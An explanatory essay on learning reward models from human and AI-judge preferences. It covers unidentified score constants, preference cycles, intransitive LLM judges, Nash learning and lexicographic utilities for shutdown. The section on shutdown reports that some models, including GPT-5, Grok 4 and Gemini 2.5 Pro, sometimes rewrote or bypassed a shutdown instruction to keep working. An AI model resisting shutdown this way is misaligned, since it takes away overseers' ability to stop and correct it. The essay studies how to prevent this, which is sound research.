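When parents prefer an answer that mentions scholarships to one that doesn't, training raises a, and the model can then rank answers to a question that no parent has seen. But both answers to a medical question have the third feature, so its weight, v, cancels in every comparison. v therefore keeps its initial value unless a penalty pulls it towards zero. The parents' choices don't determine whether medical answers as a whole score above or below the rest.

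The weights a and b also rest on the assumption that scholarships and accuracy matter as much in one kind of question as in another. A more flexible network could learn different weights for each domain, but it would need comparisons from each domain. If the parents never compared medical answers, the model's ranking of those answers comes from their views on university courses.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network trained this way approaches the true scores up to an additive constant. They assume that the true score is a smooth function of the embedding and that few comparisons are nearly one-sided. They measure the error on pairs like those in the training data. If each training pair compares two responses to the same prompt, the theorem covers score differences within a prompt but leaves open how score levels compare across prompts.

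Whether a dataset links two answers therefore depends on the network as well as the graph. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity, which builds on *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). For each pair of reward functions the network could represent, they divide how much the functions' score differences disagree on the training comparisons by how much they disagree on the comparisons that matter in use. Connectivity is the smallest of these ratios. If it is zero, two functions can fit the training data equally well and still disagree on the comparisons that matter in use. In the example above, connectivity is zero for comparisons between prompts, because changing v does not affect the training comparisons.

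Pukdee and colleagues tested how much connectivity matters for data built from the best of N answers. When N is large, the best answers appear in nearly every comparison and middling answers are rarely compared with each other. On synthetic data with 131,072 comparisons, reward models trained with N = 2 were up to 10 per cent more accurate than those trained with N = 8. With few comparisons, the larger N did better because the answers being compared differed more clearly. On real prompts, small N caught up with large N as the data grew but never did better, perhaps because that test depended less on middling answers.

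### What the size of a difference reflects

The same work shows that a score difference may have little to do with strength of preference. In one of its settings, a judge who never errs picks the best of N answers as "chosen", and the "rejected" answer is a separate random draw. Suppose A is better than 90 per cent of what the language model writes and B is better than 45 per cent. If no single answer is common, the theory of Pukdee and colleagues implies that A's score exceeds B's by about (N − 1) × log(0.90/0.45). This is 0.69 for N = 2, 2.08 for N = 4 and 10.4 for N = 16. Converted to probabilities that A is preferred to B, these differences are 67 per cent, 89 per cent and more than 99.99 per cent. A correctly scores higher than B each time, but the size of the difference changes with N even though the judge's preferences stay the same.

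In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain that an ordinary label shows which of two answers an annotator prefers but not how strongly, so the model has to infer strength by generalising between comparisons. Their method adds a clue to strength, such as how quickly the annotator decided, since quick choices often indicate strong preferences. It compares response times only within similar groups, such as the choices of one annotator, because some people are always slower than others. In simulations where the true values were known, the method needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to match its accuracy or its strength estimates. Preference strength matters whenever someone averages scores or weighs risks, but a developer who only wants the best answer doesn't need it.

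### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues use this last point to argue against relying on the Bradley–Terry model. They require only order consistency, meaning that the learned scores must be an order-preserving transformation of the true ones. They apply this requirement to any two answers, including answers to different prompts. This is stricter than best-of-N sampling requires, because the winners would be the same even if each prompt had its own order-preserving transformation.

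Nobody can observe the true order, so Sun and colleagues ask whether a model that matches the annotators' labels also matches the truth. Their proposition has three conditions:

- Annotators pick the truly better answer with a probability ξ that lies between one half and one and increases with the true difference.
- The model agrees with the labels on at least a share 1 − δε of comparisons, where δ is between 0 and 1 and ε is below 0.15.
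- For all but a share κ of comparisons, ξ is at least ε + √(1 − 3ε + ε²).

The model then orders at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly. With ε = 0.05 and δ = κ = 0.1, the model is only guaranteed to order at least 60 per cent of pairs correctly, even though it has to agree with 99.5 per cent of the labels and annotators have to be right at least 97.3 per cent of the time on nine pairs in ten.

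A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. The model can get a pair wrong only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong. In this example, the model disagrees with the label on at most 0.5 per cent of pairs and the label is wrong on at most 7.4 per cent, so the model is right on at least 92 per cent. The published bound is looser because its proof multiplies by the annotators' accuracy twice. Both arguments depend on the first condition. If most annotators wrongly favour long answers, a model that matches their labels will learn the wrong order, and more labels won't correct it.

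Developers who need only the order of answers can use an ordinary classifier. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, one labelled "chosen" and one labelled "rejected", and train a classifier on them. An answer's score is the log-odds the classifier gives for "chosen". This score estimates how often the answer wins, which depends on its rivals. An answer with a true value of 1 beats rivals worth 0 about 73 per cent of the time, while an answer worth 2 beats rivals worth 3 only about 27 per cent of the time. If these are answers to different prompts, the classifier ranks the worse one higher. It ranks answers to the same prompt correctly when they face the same rivals.

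The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs with six language models: three open models and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing reward model replaced human annotators, with random errors added to its choices. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 answers, and the existing reward model scored the picks.

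The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models and lost less accuracy as labelling errors became more common, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Error rates ran from 5 to 38 per cent. Most of that range falls outside the proposition, because the proposition requires agreement with new labels above 85 per cent, and when errors are random, no model can agree with new labels more often than the annotators are right. The results are therefore evidence for classifiers that is separate from the proposition, and they come from a simulation in which every answer had a true score by design.

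### Linking prompts and anchoring scores

Comparing answers to different prompts can settle the constants. Sun and colleagues drew two prompts at random, with an answer to each, and asked a simulated annotator which answer was better. Reward models trained on these comparisons picked better answers than those trained on the usual comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The benefit was greatest when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality, because comparing such answers with each other produces many wrong labels.

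A person may find it much harder than the simulated annotator did to compare answers to different prompts. A parent can say which of two answers about scholarships is more useful, but may have no view on whether either is better than an answer about game design. The simulated annotator could always choose because it scored every answer. If it had been trained only on comparisons within prompts, its comparisons between prompts would depend on constants that no data had fixed.

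Absolute judgments avoid the need for such comparisons. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) add labels that place each answer above or below two fixed thresholds, in effect calling it bad, normal or good. They developed these "anchors" for a model that gives every answer an average score r and a spread s, where a large spread represents disagreement about the answer. Comparisons alone cannot determine r and s, because the choice probabilities stay the same if you add a constant to every r, or multiply every r and every s by the same positive number.

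Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, remove this freedom. If judgments of an answer follow a normal distribution, the share that falls above a threshold shows how many spreads the average lies above it. Call these distances z₁ and z₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84 per cent of judgments place an answer above the lower one and 50 per cent place it above the upper one, the distances are 1 and 0, so the average r is 1 and the spread s is 2. For a second answer, with 98 per cent above the lower threshold and 50 per cent above the upper one, z₁ would be about 2, giving the same average but a spread of only about 1. People would like the two answers equally well on average but disagree more about the first.

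The calculation works for each answer separately, so it also removes the unknown constant for each prompt, provided that "good" means the same thing for every prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single threshold would be enough because the model already fixes the amount of noise. In principle, a developer would need anchor judgments for only one answer in each group connected by comparisons, since the comparisons determine the rest.

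Fang and colleagues took their anchor labels from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek's language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the resulting scores. With labels from the smaller DeepSeek judge and comparisons from the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 80.4 per cent, up from 71.7 for a Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it fell slightly, from 59.3 to 58.2 per cent. With comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset, anchors raised accuracy on both benchmarks, from 79.4 to 83.8 per cent on RewardBench and from 60.9 to 61.4 on PPE-P.

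The Bradley–Terry models had no access to DeepSeek's judgments, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information rather than from solving the problem of constants. The proof also assumes that the labels reflect the same spread of opinion as the comparisons, but these labels were made by cutting one judge's scores at two percentiles, so they contain no disagreement between people. If a developer anchored the parents' reward model this way, the parents' choices would still shape the order of answers to each question, but DeepSeek's judgments would largely decide which answers count as good.

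## Preferences that run in a circle: tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

A reward model scores every answer even when the annotators' preferences form a cycle, which no scores can fit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) illustrate the problem in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* with three answers to one prompt. Annotators choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

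Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two scores. A chance of two thirds has log-odds of log 2, or 0.693, so the scores would have to satisfy three equations:

r(A) − r(B) = log 2
r(B) − r(C) = log 2
r(C) − r(A) = log 2

The left-hand sides add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right-hand sides add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, so no scores satisfy all three equations. In general, scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every circle of answers.

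Preferences can fail this condition without forming a cycle. Suppose 75 per cent of people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. These majorities give the order A, B, C, but the log-odds around the circle add up to 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.10 = 1.10 instead of zero. The best-fitting scores still put the answers in the right order, but they predict majorities of 68, 68 and 82 per cent instead of 75 per cent for each pair.

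### The scores that fit a cycle best

Training picks the scores with the lowest average loss. If two thirds of choices favour the first answer of a pair and its score is higher by d, the expected loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + d/3. Around the circle the three differences sum to zero, so the d/3 terms cancel. The remaining terms curve upwards in d, so their sum is smallest when the three differences are equal, which means they are all zero. A, B and C therefore get the same score, and the model predicts that annotators will split evenly on every pair.

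The loss is then 0.693 per comparison, while a model that predicted the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637. The gap of about 0.057 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural) is small enough for a developer to overlook. But the scores now represent the weak ordering A ~ B ~ C, just as they would if annotators could not tell the answers apart, even though a clear majority prefers one answer in every pair.

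The three scores come out equal only if annotators compare all three pairs equally often. If they compare C with A a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the best-fitting scores put A above B and B above C by 0.52 each. The model then predicts that 74 per cent will choose A over C, although two thirds prefer C. Chance variation in the sample can also make the scores unequal. If 70 per cent of the sampled choices favour A over B and the other pairs stay at two thirds, the fitted order is A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three majorities.

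Scores are always transitive, even if the annotators' preferences are not, so a developer has to look for cycles in the comparisons themselves. Standard data rarely allow this. A cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, so a dataset with two answers per prompt cannot contain one. Annotators who rank several answers at once, as they did for InstructGPT, cannot report a cycle either, because a ranking puts all the answers in a single order.

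### Why a richer representation can reveal cycles

Dong, Yu and Poupart focus mainly on how much detail the embedding contains. Two answers with the same embedding must get the same score. In their example, the embedding can contain two features. Answer A has only the first, B only the second, and C both. If the embedding keeps only the first feature, A and C must get the same score, even though two thirds of choices favour C.

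They measure a reward model by its excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a model that knew every choice probability. They prove that the excess loss is the sum of two terms:

- The embedding loss is the information lost when the model merges answers with the same embedding and replaces their choice probabilities with an average.
- The agreement cost is the further loss that arises when no scores, or at least not the model's scores, reproduce those averages.

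In the example, an embedding with only the first feature merges A and C. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so the merged answer beats B half the time on average. Equal scores fit that average perfectly. With both features, the embedding loses nothing, but the scores have to fit the whole cycle. The losses, in nats per pair of different answers, are:

| Features in the embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
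|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

In general, if an embedding gains detail without losing any distinction it already made, the embedding loss can only fall or stay the same. The agreement cost can rise, because a more detailed embedding separates more answers and can expose more cycles. Dong and colleagues sum the log-odds around each circle of three answers and prove that the agreement cost is at least one eighteenth of the average squared sum, with each circle weighted by p(1 − p) for its most one-sided pair. When answers are drawn at random from the example, so that a third of pairs match an answer with itself, this minimum is 0.012 and the true cost is 0.038.

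Dong and colleagues conclude that an embedding of intermediate size can be best, but their bounds don't establish this. A more detailed embedding can reproduce any scores that a coarser one allows by giving equal scores to the answers the coarser one merged, so adding detail cannot raise the lowest achievable loss on the same preferences. In the example, that loss stays the same and only its source changes. A larger network may still do worse in practice because it overfits a small dataset, but that problem would exist even without cycles.

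Further training may not help either. Dong and colleagues analyse a process in which the language model shifts towards high-scoring answers and developers then refit the reward model to the new mix of answers. Neither term necessarily falls from one round to the next, and the process settles only when all remaining answers have equal scores. The total excess loss rose in their ten-round simulation.

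### Jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues first simulated several types of annotators. Each type's preferences combined a ranking shared by all types, a cyclic part that differed between types, and random variation. The researchers then used three datasets of human judgments. Jester contains ratings of jokes on a continuous scale, Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains choices between chatbot answers in multi-turn conversations. The researchers converted the Jester ratings and Sushi rankings into pairwise preferences.

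Dong and colleagues used two existing language models to turn the jokes, sushi names and chatbot answers into embeddings. They varied the number of dimensions they kept, fitted one score to each group of items that the shortened embedding could not distinguish, and computed both terms of the excess loss. They repeated the analysis for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

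The plotted curves show that as the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, in the simulation and on all three real datasets. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Perfectly fitted scores could not produce such a minimum, so imperfect fitting may be responsible. The researchers fitted the scores by gradient descent with shrinking steps, which can stop short of the best fit when there are many scores. For DPO, they kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group instead of refitting them.

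A rising agreement cost also doesn't show that people's preferences form cycles. Each Jester user gave numerical ratings and each Sushi user gave a ranking, so every individual's preferences were transitive. Any cycle in those two datasets comes from combining people. There may be few such cycles, since the agreement cost is positive even for preferences with a clear order, like the 75 per cent majorities above. The curves show how badly scores fit the pooled choices, but not how many triples of jokes or sushi form a cycle. Only MT-Bench recorded direct choices between pairs, so a single judge could have contradicted himself.

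### One person's cycles and a group's cycles

Each of the three stakeholders in the earlier voting example had a coherent ranking, yet their combined choices would produce exactly the two-thirds pattern. Dong and colleagues assume that each annotator has a coherent ranking too, since in their theory every annotator has a utility for each answer.

A single person can also have cyclic preferences. Suppose a parent prefers the shorter of two answers unless the longer one has at least two fewer errors:

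| Answer | Words | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 |
| B | 200 | 2 |
| C | 300 | 1 |

She picks A over B and B over C because, in each pair, the first is shorter and has only one more error. But she picks C over A because C has two fewer errors. Her rule is easy to understand and she applies it consistently, yet no utility function represents her choices.

The psychologist Amos Tversky described cyclic preferences in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He had people choose repeatedly between gambles that traded a better chance of winning against a larger prize. Some chose the larger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart, which led to cycles. Later re-analyses found fewer cycles than Tversky had, because people who choose partly at random can seem to have cyclic preferences when they don't. Uneven attention to the options can also produce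 apparent cycles.

If a cycle comes from combining the choices of three people with coherent rankings, a separate reward model for each person could recover that person's ranking. If one person's settled preferences are cyclic, she has no ranking to recover, and any ranking from a reward model misrepresents at least one of her preferences. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to record who made each choice and ask the same person about all three pairs, preferably more than once.

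### Cycles in the verdicts of language models

Language models label comparisons cheaply enough that researchers can have them judge every pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three language models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a common test of chatbots. They had a judge model compare all three pairs, each in both orders to offset any preference for the first or second position, and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the verdicts were intransitive on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, depending on which three models supplied the answers. The rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was 21 to 23 per cent. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

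Later measurements of circular preferences also vary widely. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o had the lowest rate of circular preferences among the judges tested. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) asked four language models to compare eight summaries of each of 30 news documents. The rates for judgments of coherence were lower than those in *LFQA-HP-1M*, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.

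| Measurement | Judge | Intransitive triples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% |
| | Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% |
| | Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% |

A judge with a low average rate of cycles can still be very unreliable on a few documents. Each document's eight summaries make 56 triples, and Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle for 33 to 50 per cent of documents, depending on the judge. When the judges assessed other qualities, such as fluency, the figure reached 67 per cent. Mistral's cycles were concentrated in certain documents. If its rate of 4.1 per cent had applied independently to every triple, about 90 per cent of documents would have contained a cycle, but only half did. On its worst document,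 17 of the 56 triples were cycles, more than the 14 expected if coin tosses had decided each comparison.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a standard measure for such cases, the coefficient of consistency introduced by the statisticians Kendall and Smith. It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. Eight items can form at most 20 cycles, so Mistral's worst document, with 17 cycles, gets 1 − 17/20, or 0.15. A reward model trained on those verdicts would still rank the eight summaries, even though the verdicts contain almost no consistent ranking for it to learn.

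Many cycles are harmless because they come from guessing between equally good answers. A judge who guesses on all three pairs among three such answers will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a well-calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on close pairs, and cites a finding that ties caused 85 to 90 per cent of transitivity violations. These preferences form a weak ordering with ties, which equal scores represent correctly. In Dong and colleagues' example, however, two thirds of choices favour the same answer in each pair, so the answers are not tied. A developer can distinguish the two cases by repeating each comparison, because verdicts on tied answers will tend towards an even split.

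Averaging also removes many cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all instructions, they found none among the 20 language models they compared. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know which chatbot is better overall, but less useful for training a reward model, which has to rank individual answers to the same prompt.

Gupta and Kumar also tried to remove the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. The resulting rankings did not consistently match human rankings better than a simple count of wins did. The rank correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.64 for the Llama judge but fell from 0.71 to 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini.

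Larger models' preferences may contain fewer cycles when the options are very different. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two situations they preferred, from a set of 500 that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. In random triples, the chance of a cycle dropped below 1 per cent for the largest models. Such varied situations probably include fewer near-ties than eight summaries of one document. The models were also stating their own preferences, so the result is weak evidence of how consistently they would judge answers on someone else's behalf.

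### Several orderings in one language model

A language model that applies different rankings on different occasions could produce cycles, as a group of people can. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They used four sets of 50 items: jokes compared by funniness, American cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a driverless car might hit. Each model compared every pair in both orders under four prompt wordings.

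They first tested strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, the condition is violated even though there is no cycle. All seven models violated it more than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the prompt fixed. There were also cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

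Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five sets of scores. For each comparison, the model selects set k with probability πₖ. Then, with probability αₖ, it picks either option with equal probability; otherwise, it chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula using that set's scores. To test the model, they hid all comparisons of some pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, several sets of scores predicted the hidden choices at least as well as one set. The gains were largest for the driverless-car dilemmas and the half-lives.

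The additional rankings don't always represent different values. On the dilemmas, the human data divided into three rankings: one that protected children and pregnant women (59 per cent of the weight), one that protected doctors and executives (26 per cent), and a smaller third. But DeepSeek-R1 14B also produced several rankings of cities by population, which is a matter of fact. Two of them put Denver third and the main one put it forty-first, when its correct rank was nineteenth. So a developer who finds several rankings in a judge's verdicts can't assume that each belongs to a group of stakeholders.

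The evidence for distinct rankings has other weaknesses. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, a single ranking had nearly all the weight, so several rankings cannot explain the violations there. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for the dilemmas, close to the limit of five, and in simulations the method became less reliable at five. Chawla and colleagues also compared their model only with single rankings in which every item's score is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues' method lets the noise differ between items, so a single ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model's estimates of New York's and Chicago's populations have little noise but its estimate of Denver's has a lot, it may compare the first two more reliably than either with Denver.

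### Scoring pairs instead of answers

Some preference models don't score answers individually. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. The simplest, such as PairRM, take two answers together and predict which one people will prefer. They can represent any cycle because they make a separate prediction for every pair. However, comparing every pair among 500 answers takes 124,750 predictions, instead of 500 individual scores.

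The General Preference Model takes less computation. It turns each answer into a list of numbers and computes the log-odds for a pair from the two lists, using a formula whose result changes sign when the answers are swapped. With two numbers per answer, each answer can be a point on a circle, and the log-odds are proportional to the sine of the angle between the two points. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart each beat the next, and multiplying the sine by 0.8 gives log-odds of almost exactly log 2 for each pair. The model can therefore fit the cycle that ordinary scores could not.

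But the model may not be able to represent an answer that is better than all three. To beat them, the new answer would need all three to lie in the half of the circle that starts at its own position, and three points 120 degrees apart never fit into one half. Longer lists of numbers help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length there is a cycle for which the model cannot represent an answer that beats every member.

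Their solution is to add an ordinary score difference to the cyclic term:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B).

For the three 75 per cent majorities described earlier, one such split gives A, B and C scores of 0.73, 0 and −0.73. The cyclic term adds 0.37 to the log-odds of A over B, of B over C, and of C over A, which reproduces all three majorities. In the pure two-thirds cycle, the scores are equal and the cyclic term alone accounts for the majorities. A developer could therefore read the scores as a ranking and use the size of the cyclic term to judge how much of the preferences that ranking fails to capture.

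Huang and colleagues report that the combined model did better than the Bradley–Terry and General Preference models on RewardBench 2, for instance by 1.23 per cent when built on Google's small Gemma-2B. RewardBench 2 labels answers as right or wrong, so its labels contain no cycles. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the cyclic term learned real cycles in people's preferences.

### Choosing without a ranking

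A developer who has a model of pairwise preferences still needs a way to train the language model. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats this as a game between two language models. Each writes an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The goal is a language model that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

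Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′. A language model that solves this problem wins at least half the time against any other, because the game is the same for both sides. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the solution is to give that answer every time.

In the two-thirds cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Against an opponent who always answers A, the language model ties when it answers A, wins a third of the time with B, and wins two thirds of the time with C. Counting a tie as half a win, it wins half the time on average. A language model that always gave the same answer would lose two thirds of the time to an opponent who gave the answer that beats that one.

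Nash learning can favour a different answer from the one with the highest Bradley–Terry score. Suppose 90 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. Fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, Bradley–Terry scores put A first because it wins most often overall, mainly by beating B. Nash learning gives C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each, because C beats A, and B, the only answer that beats C, loses badly to A.

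Nash learning provides a guarantee but no ranking. It doesn't score individual answers, so a developer cannot use it to block answers below a threshold, select training data, or show the parents how the chatbot's possible answers compare. The result can also depend on chance. Two students who ask the same question may get different answers, and in the two-thirds cycle a majority would prefer some other answer to whichever one a student receives. If the majorities come from combining many people, the guarantee applies to the average choice, not to each stakeholder. In the second example, someone who always ranks C last would still get it in two thirds of replies.

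## Ties, incomparable outcomes and absolute priorities: the example of an agent that must accept shutdown

A stakeholder's preferences may be hard to represent with one score per outcome even if they contain no cycles. She may have no view on which of two outcomes is better, or she may want one requirement to come before everything else, however much an AI system could achieve by breaking it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study one such requirement, that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) should shut down when a human tells it to.

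### Shutdown before the task

Some language models have failed to meet this requirement. In an experiment that Benavoli and colleagues describe, a model had three tasks to complete and was warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or got around the shutdown instruction and kept working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over the user's messages.

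Benavoli and colleagues describe each outcome by two things: whether the agent shuts down or keeps running, and what it does on its task. They set three requirements:

- If the human has ordered a shutdown, blocking it is never the agent's best option.
- If she has not ordered one, causing a shutdown is never the agent's best option.
- Preferences about the task don't depend on whether the agent shuts down, and preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task.

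The third requirement means that an outcome's score can be a sum of two parts, one for shutdown and one for the task. But shutdown can't have a fixed value. If shutting down always earned points, the agent could gain by causing a shutdown that nobody ordered, and if it always cost points, the agent could gain by blocking one. The value therefore has to depend on the human's instruction:

score = γ × (1 if the agent obeys, 0 if not) + v,

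where v is the value of what the agent does on the task and γ is larger than any possible difference in v. If v lies between 0 and 5, a γ of 6 is enough, because the worst obedient outcome scores 6 and the best disobedient one scores 5.

This stops working when the values of several tasks add up. Suppose the human orders a shutdown after the agent has finished one task worth 5. Obeying gives a score of 11, but ignoring the order and finishing three such tasks in total gives 15. Raising γ to 100 only increases the number of tasks needed, since obeying then gives 105 and finishing 22 tasks gives 110. With an infinite γ, obeying would always score higher than disobeying, but every obedient outcome would have the same infinite score, so the agent would have no reason to do its task well.

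Benavoli and colleagues propose giving each outcome two numbers instead of one. The first is 1 if the agent obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total value of its work. The agent compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal. So (1, 2) ranks above (0, 1000), and (1, 5) ranks above (1, 2). This is a lexicographic utility, named after the way a dictionary orders words by first letter, then second, and so on. Such preferences are "non-Archimedean", which means no amount of the lesser good adds up to one unit of the greater.

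### One number can still rank the outcomes

A weak ordering with absolute priorities still has a real-valued utility function if its outcomes can be listed in a sequence. Benavoli and colleagues' conclusion that AI systems must use lexicographic utilities to give shutdown strict priority is therefore too strong for ranking outcomes.

The proof builds such a function by listing the outcomes as y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and defining u(A) as the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which A ≻ yₙ. The sum is never more than 1, even for an infinite list. If A ≽ B, then A ranks above every outcome that B ranks above, so u(A) ≥ u(B). If A ≻ B, then u(A) also includes the term for B, which u(B) does not, so u(A) > u(B).

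Written answers can be listed by length and then alphabetically, so the theorem always applies to them. The standard counterexample, which the economist Gérard Debreu gave in 1954, needs a continuum of outcomes. It ranks all pairs of real numbers (x, y) by x first and then by y. For every x, the pair (x, 1) beats (x, 0), so a utility function would have to give (x, 1) a higher score, leaving a gap between the two. Gaps for different values of x could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. There are more real numbers than fractions, so no utility function exists.

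The shutdown ordering has a utility function even if the total task value V can be any real number, because obedience has only two levels. One such function is

score = (1 if the agent obeys, 0 if not) + σ(V),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with V, so disobedient outcomes score below 1, obedient ones score above 1, and better work ranks higher within each group. The number of tasks makes no difference.

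These scores can't be added across tasks. A task worth 5 contributes 0.9933, and two of them together contribute 0.99995, so a developer has to total the task values before applying the function. The ranking also doesn't account for risk. If someone averages scores over uncertain results, a small chance of disobedience can again be worth accepting for better work. With the two-number version, the agent accepts no extra chance of disobedience, but a rule that strict can leave it unable to act. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never kill anyone and therefore can't drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown an easier case, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot.

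Absolute priorities are also hard to learn from comparisons. If the data don't record whether the human had ordered a shutdown, the reward model learns to favour whichever choice was more common, and the agent will tend to block shutdowns or to cause them. Even with that information, the size of γ is hard to establish. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a γ of 6 implies that annotators comparing two outcomes with equal task values choose the disobedient one about once in 400 comparisons. With a γ of 100, they would do so less than once in 10⁴³, a rate too low to confirm with any dataset. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the priority into the agent and learning only the task values from people's preferences, but they leave the implementation to future work.

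### What a score difference near zero can mean

Preferences about ordinary answers raise a different difficulty, because people often report no preference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give examples from an Anthropic dataset on which other researchers had trained ten reward models. In one, a user wants help with a running routine, and both replies ask what kind. The average score difference is 0.0027. In another, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One reply lists several themes, the other discusses poverty and homelessness at length, and the average difference is 0.0. Liu and colleagues argue that people would often call such pairs ties. That seems right for the running replies, which are nearly interchangeable. But the *Oliver Twist* replies are plainly different, and a reader might find their merits hard to weigh against each other.

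A score difference near zero can mean that the stakeholder is indifferent between two answers, that one is better by too little for her to notice, or that she can't compare them. Only indifference is a tie in a weak ordering.

Suppose answers P, Q and R are worth 0, 0.4 and 0.8 to a stakeholder who notices only differences larger than 0.5. She can't tell P from Q or Q from R, but she prefers R to P. If we treated answers she can't tell apart as tied, transitivity would make P and R tie as well, even though she prefers R. The psychologist Duncan Luce named preferences of this form semiorders in 1956. The underlying values still give a weak ordering, with R first and P last, and a reward model that learned those values would represent it correctly. Making her choose can help reveal this ordering. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would pick Q over P about 60 per cent of the time, so repeated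 choices could reveal a difference that the answer "no preference" hides.

The stakeholder who could not compare a warm and a blunt reply to a panicking speaker illustrates what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. If the replies had been tied, correcting a spelling mistake in the warm one would have made her prefer it, but she still had no preference.

But this doesn't yet prove that the replies are incomparable, because in a semiorder R can also be noticeably better than P even though the stakeholder can't tell either of them from Q. A stricter test uses four replies: the warm and the blunt one, each with and without a spelling mistake. Suppose she prefers the correct version of each but can't compare either warm reply with either blunt one. With a threshold of 0.5, each correction must add more than 0.5, so the two together add more than 1. However, the correct warm reply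 can be worth at most 0.5 more than the misspelt blunt one, and the correct blunt reply at most 0.5 more than the misspelt warm one. These two differences have the same sum as the two corrections, so that sum would have to be both above 1 and at most 1. The same contradiction arises with any other threshold, so no set of values with a single threshold fits her preferences.

### How training treats tie labels

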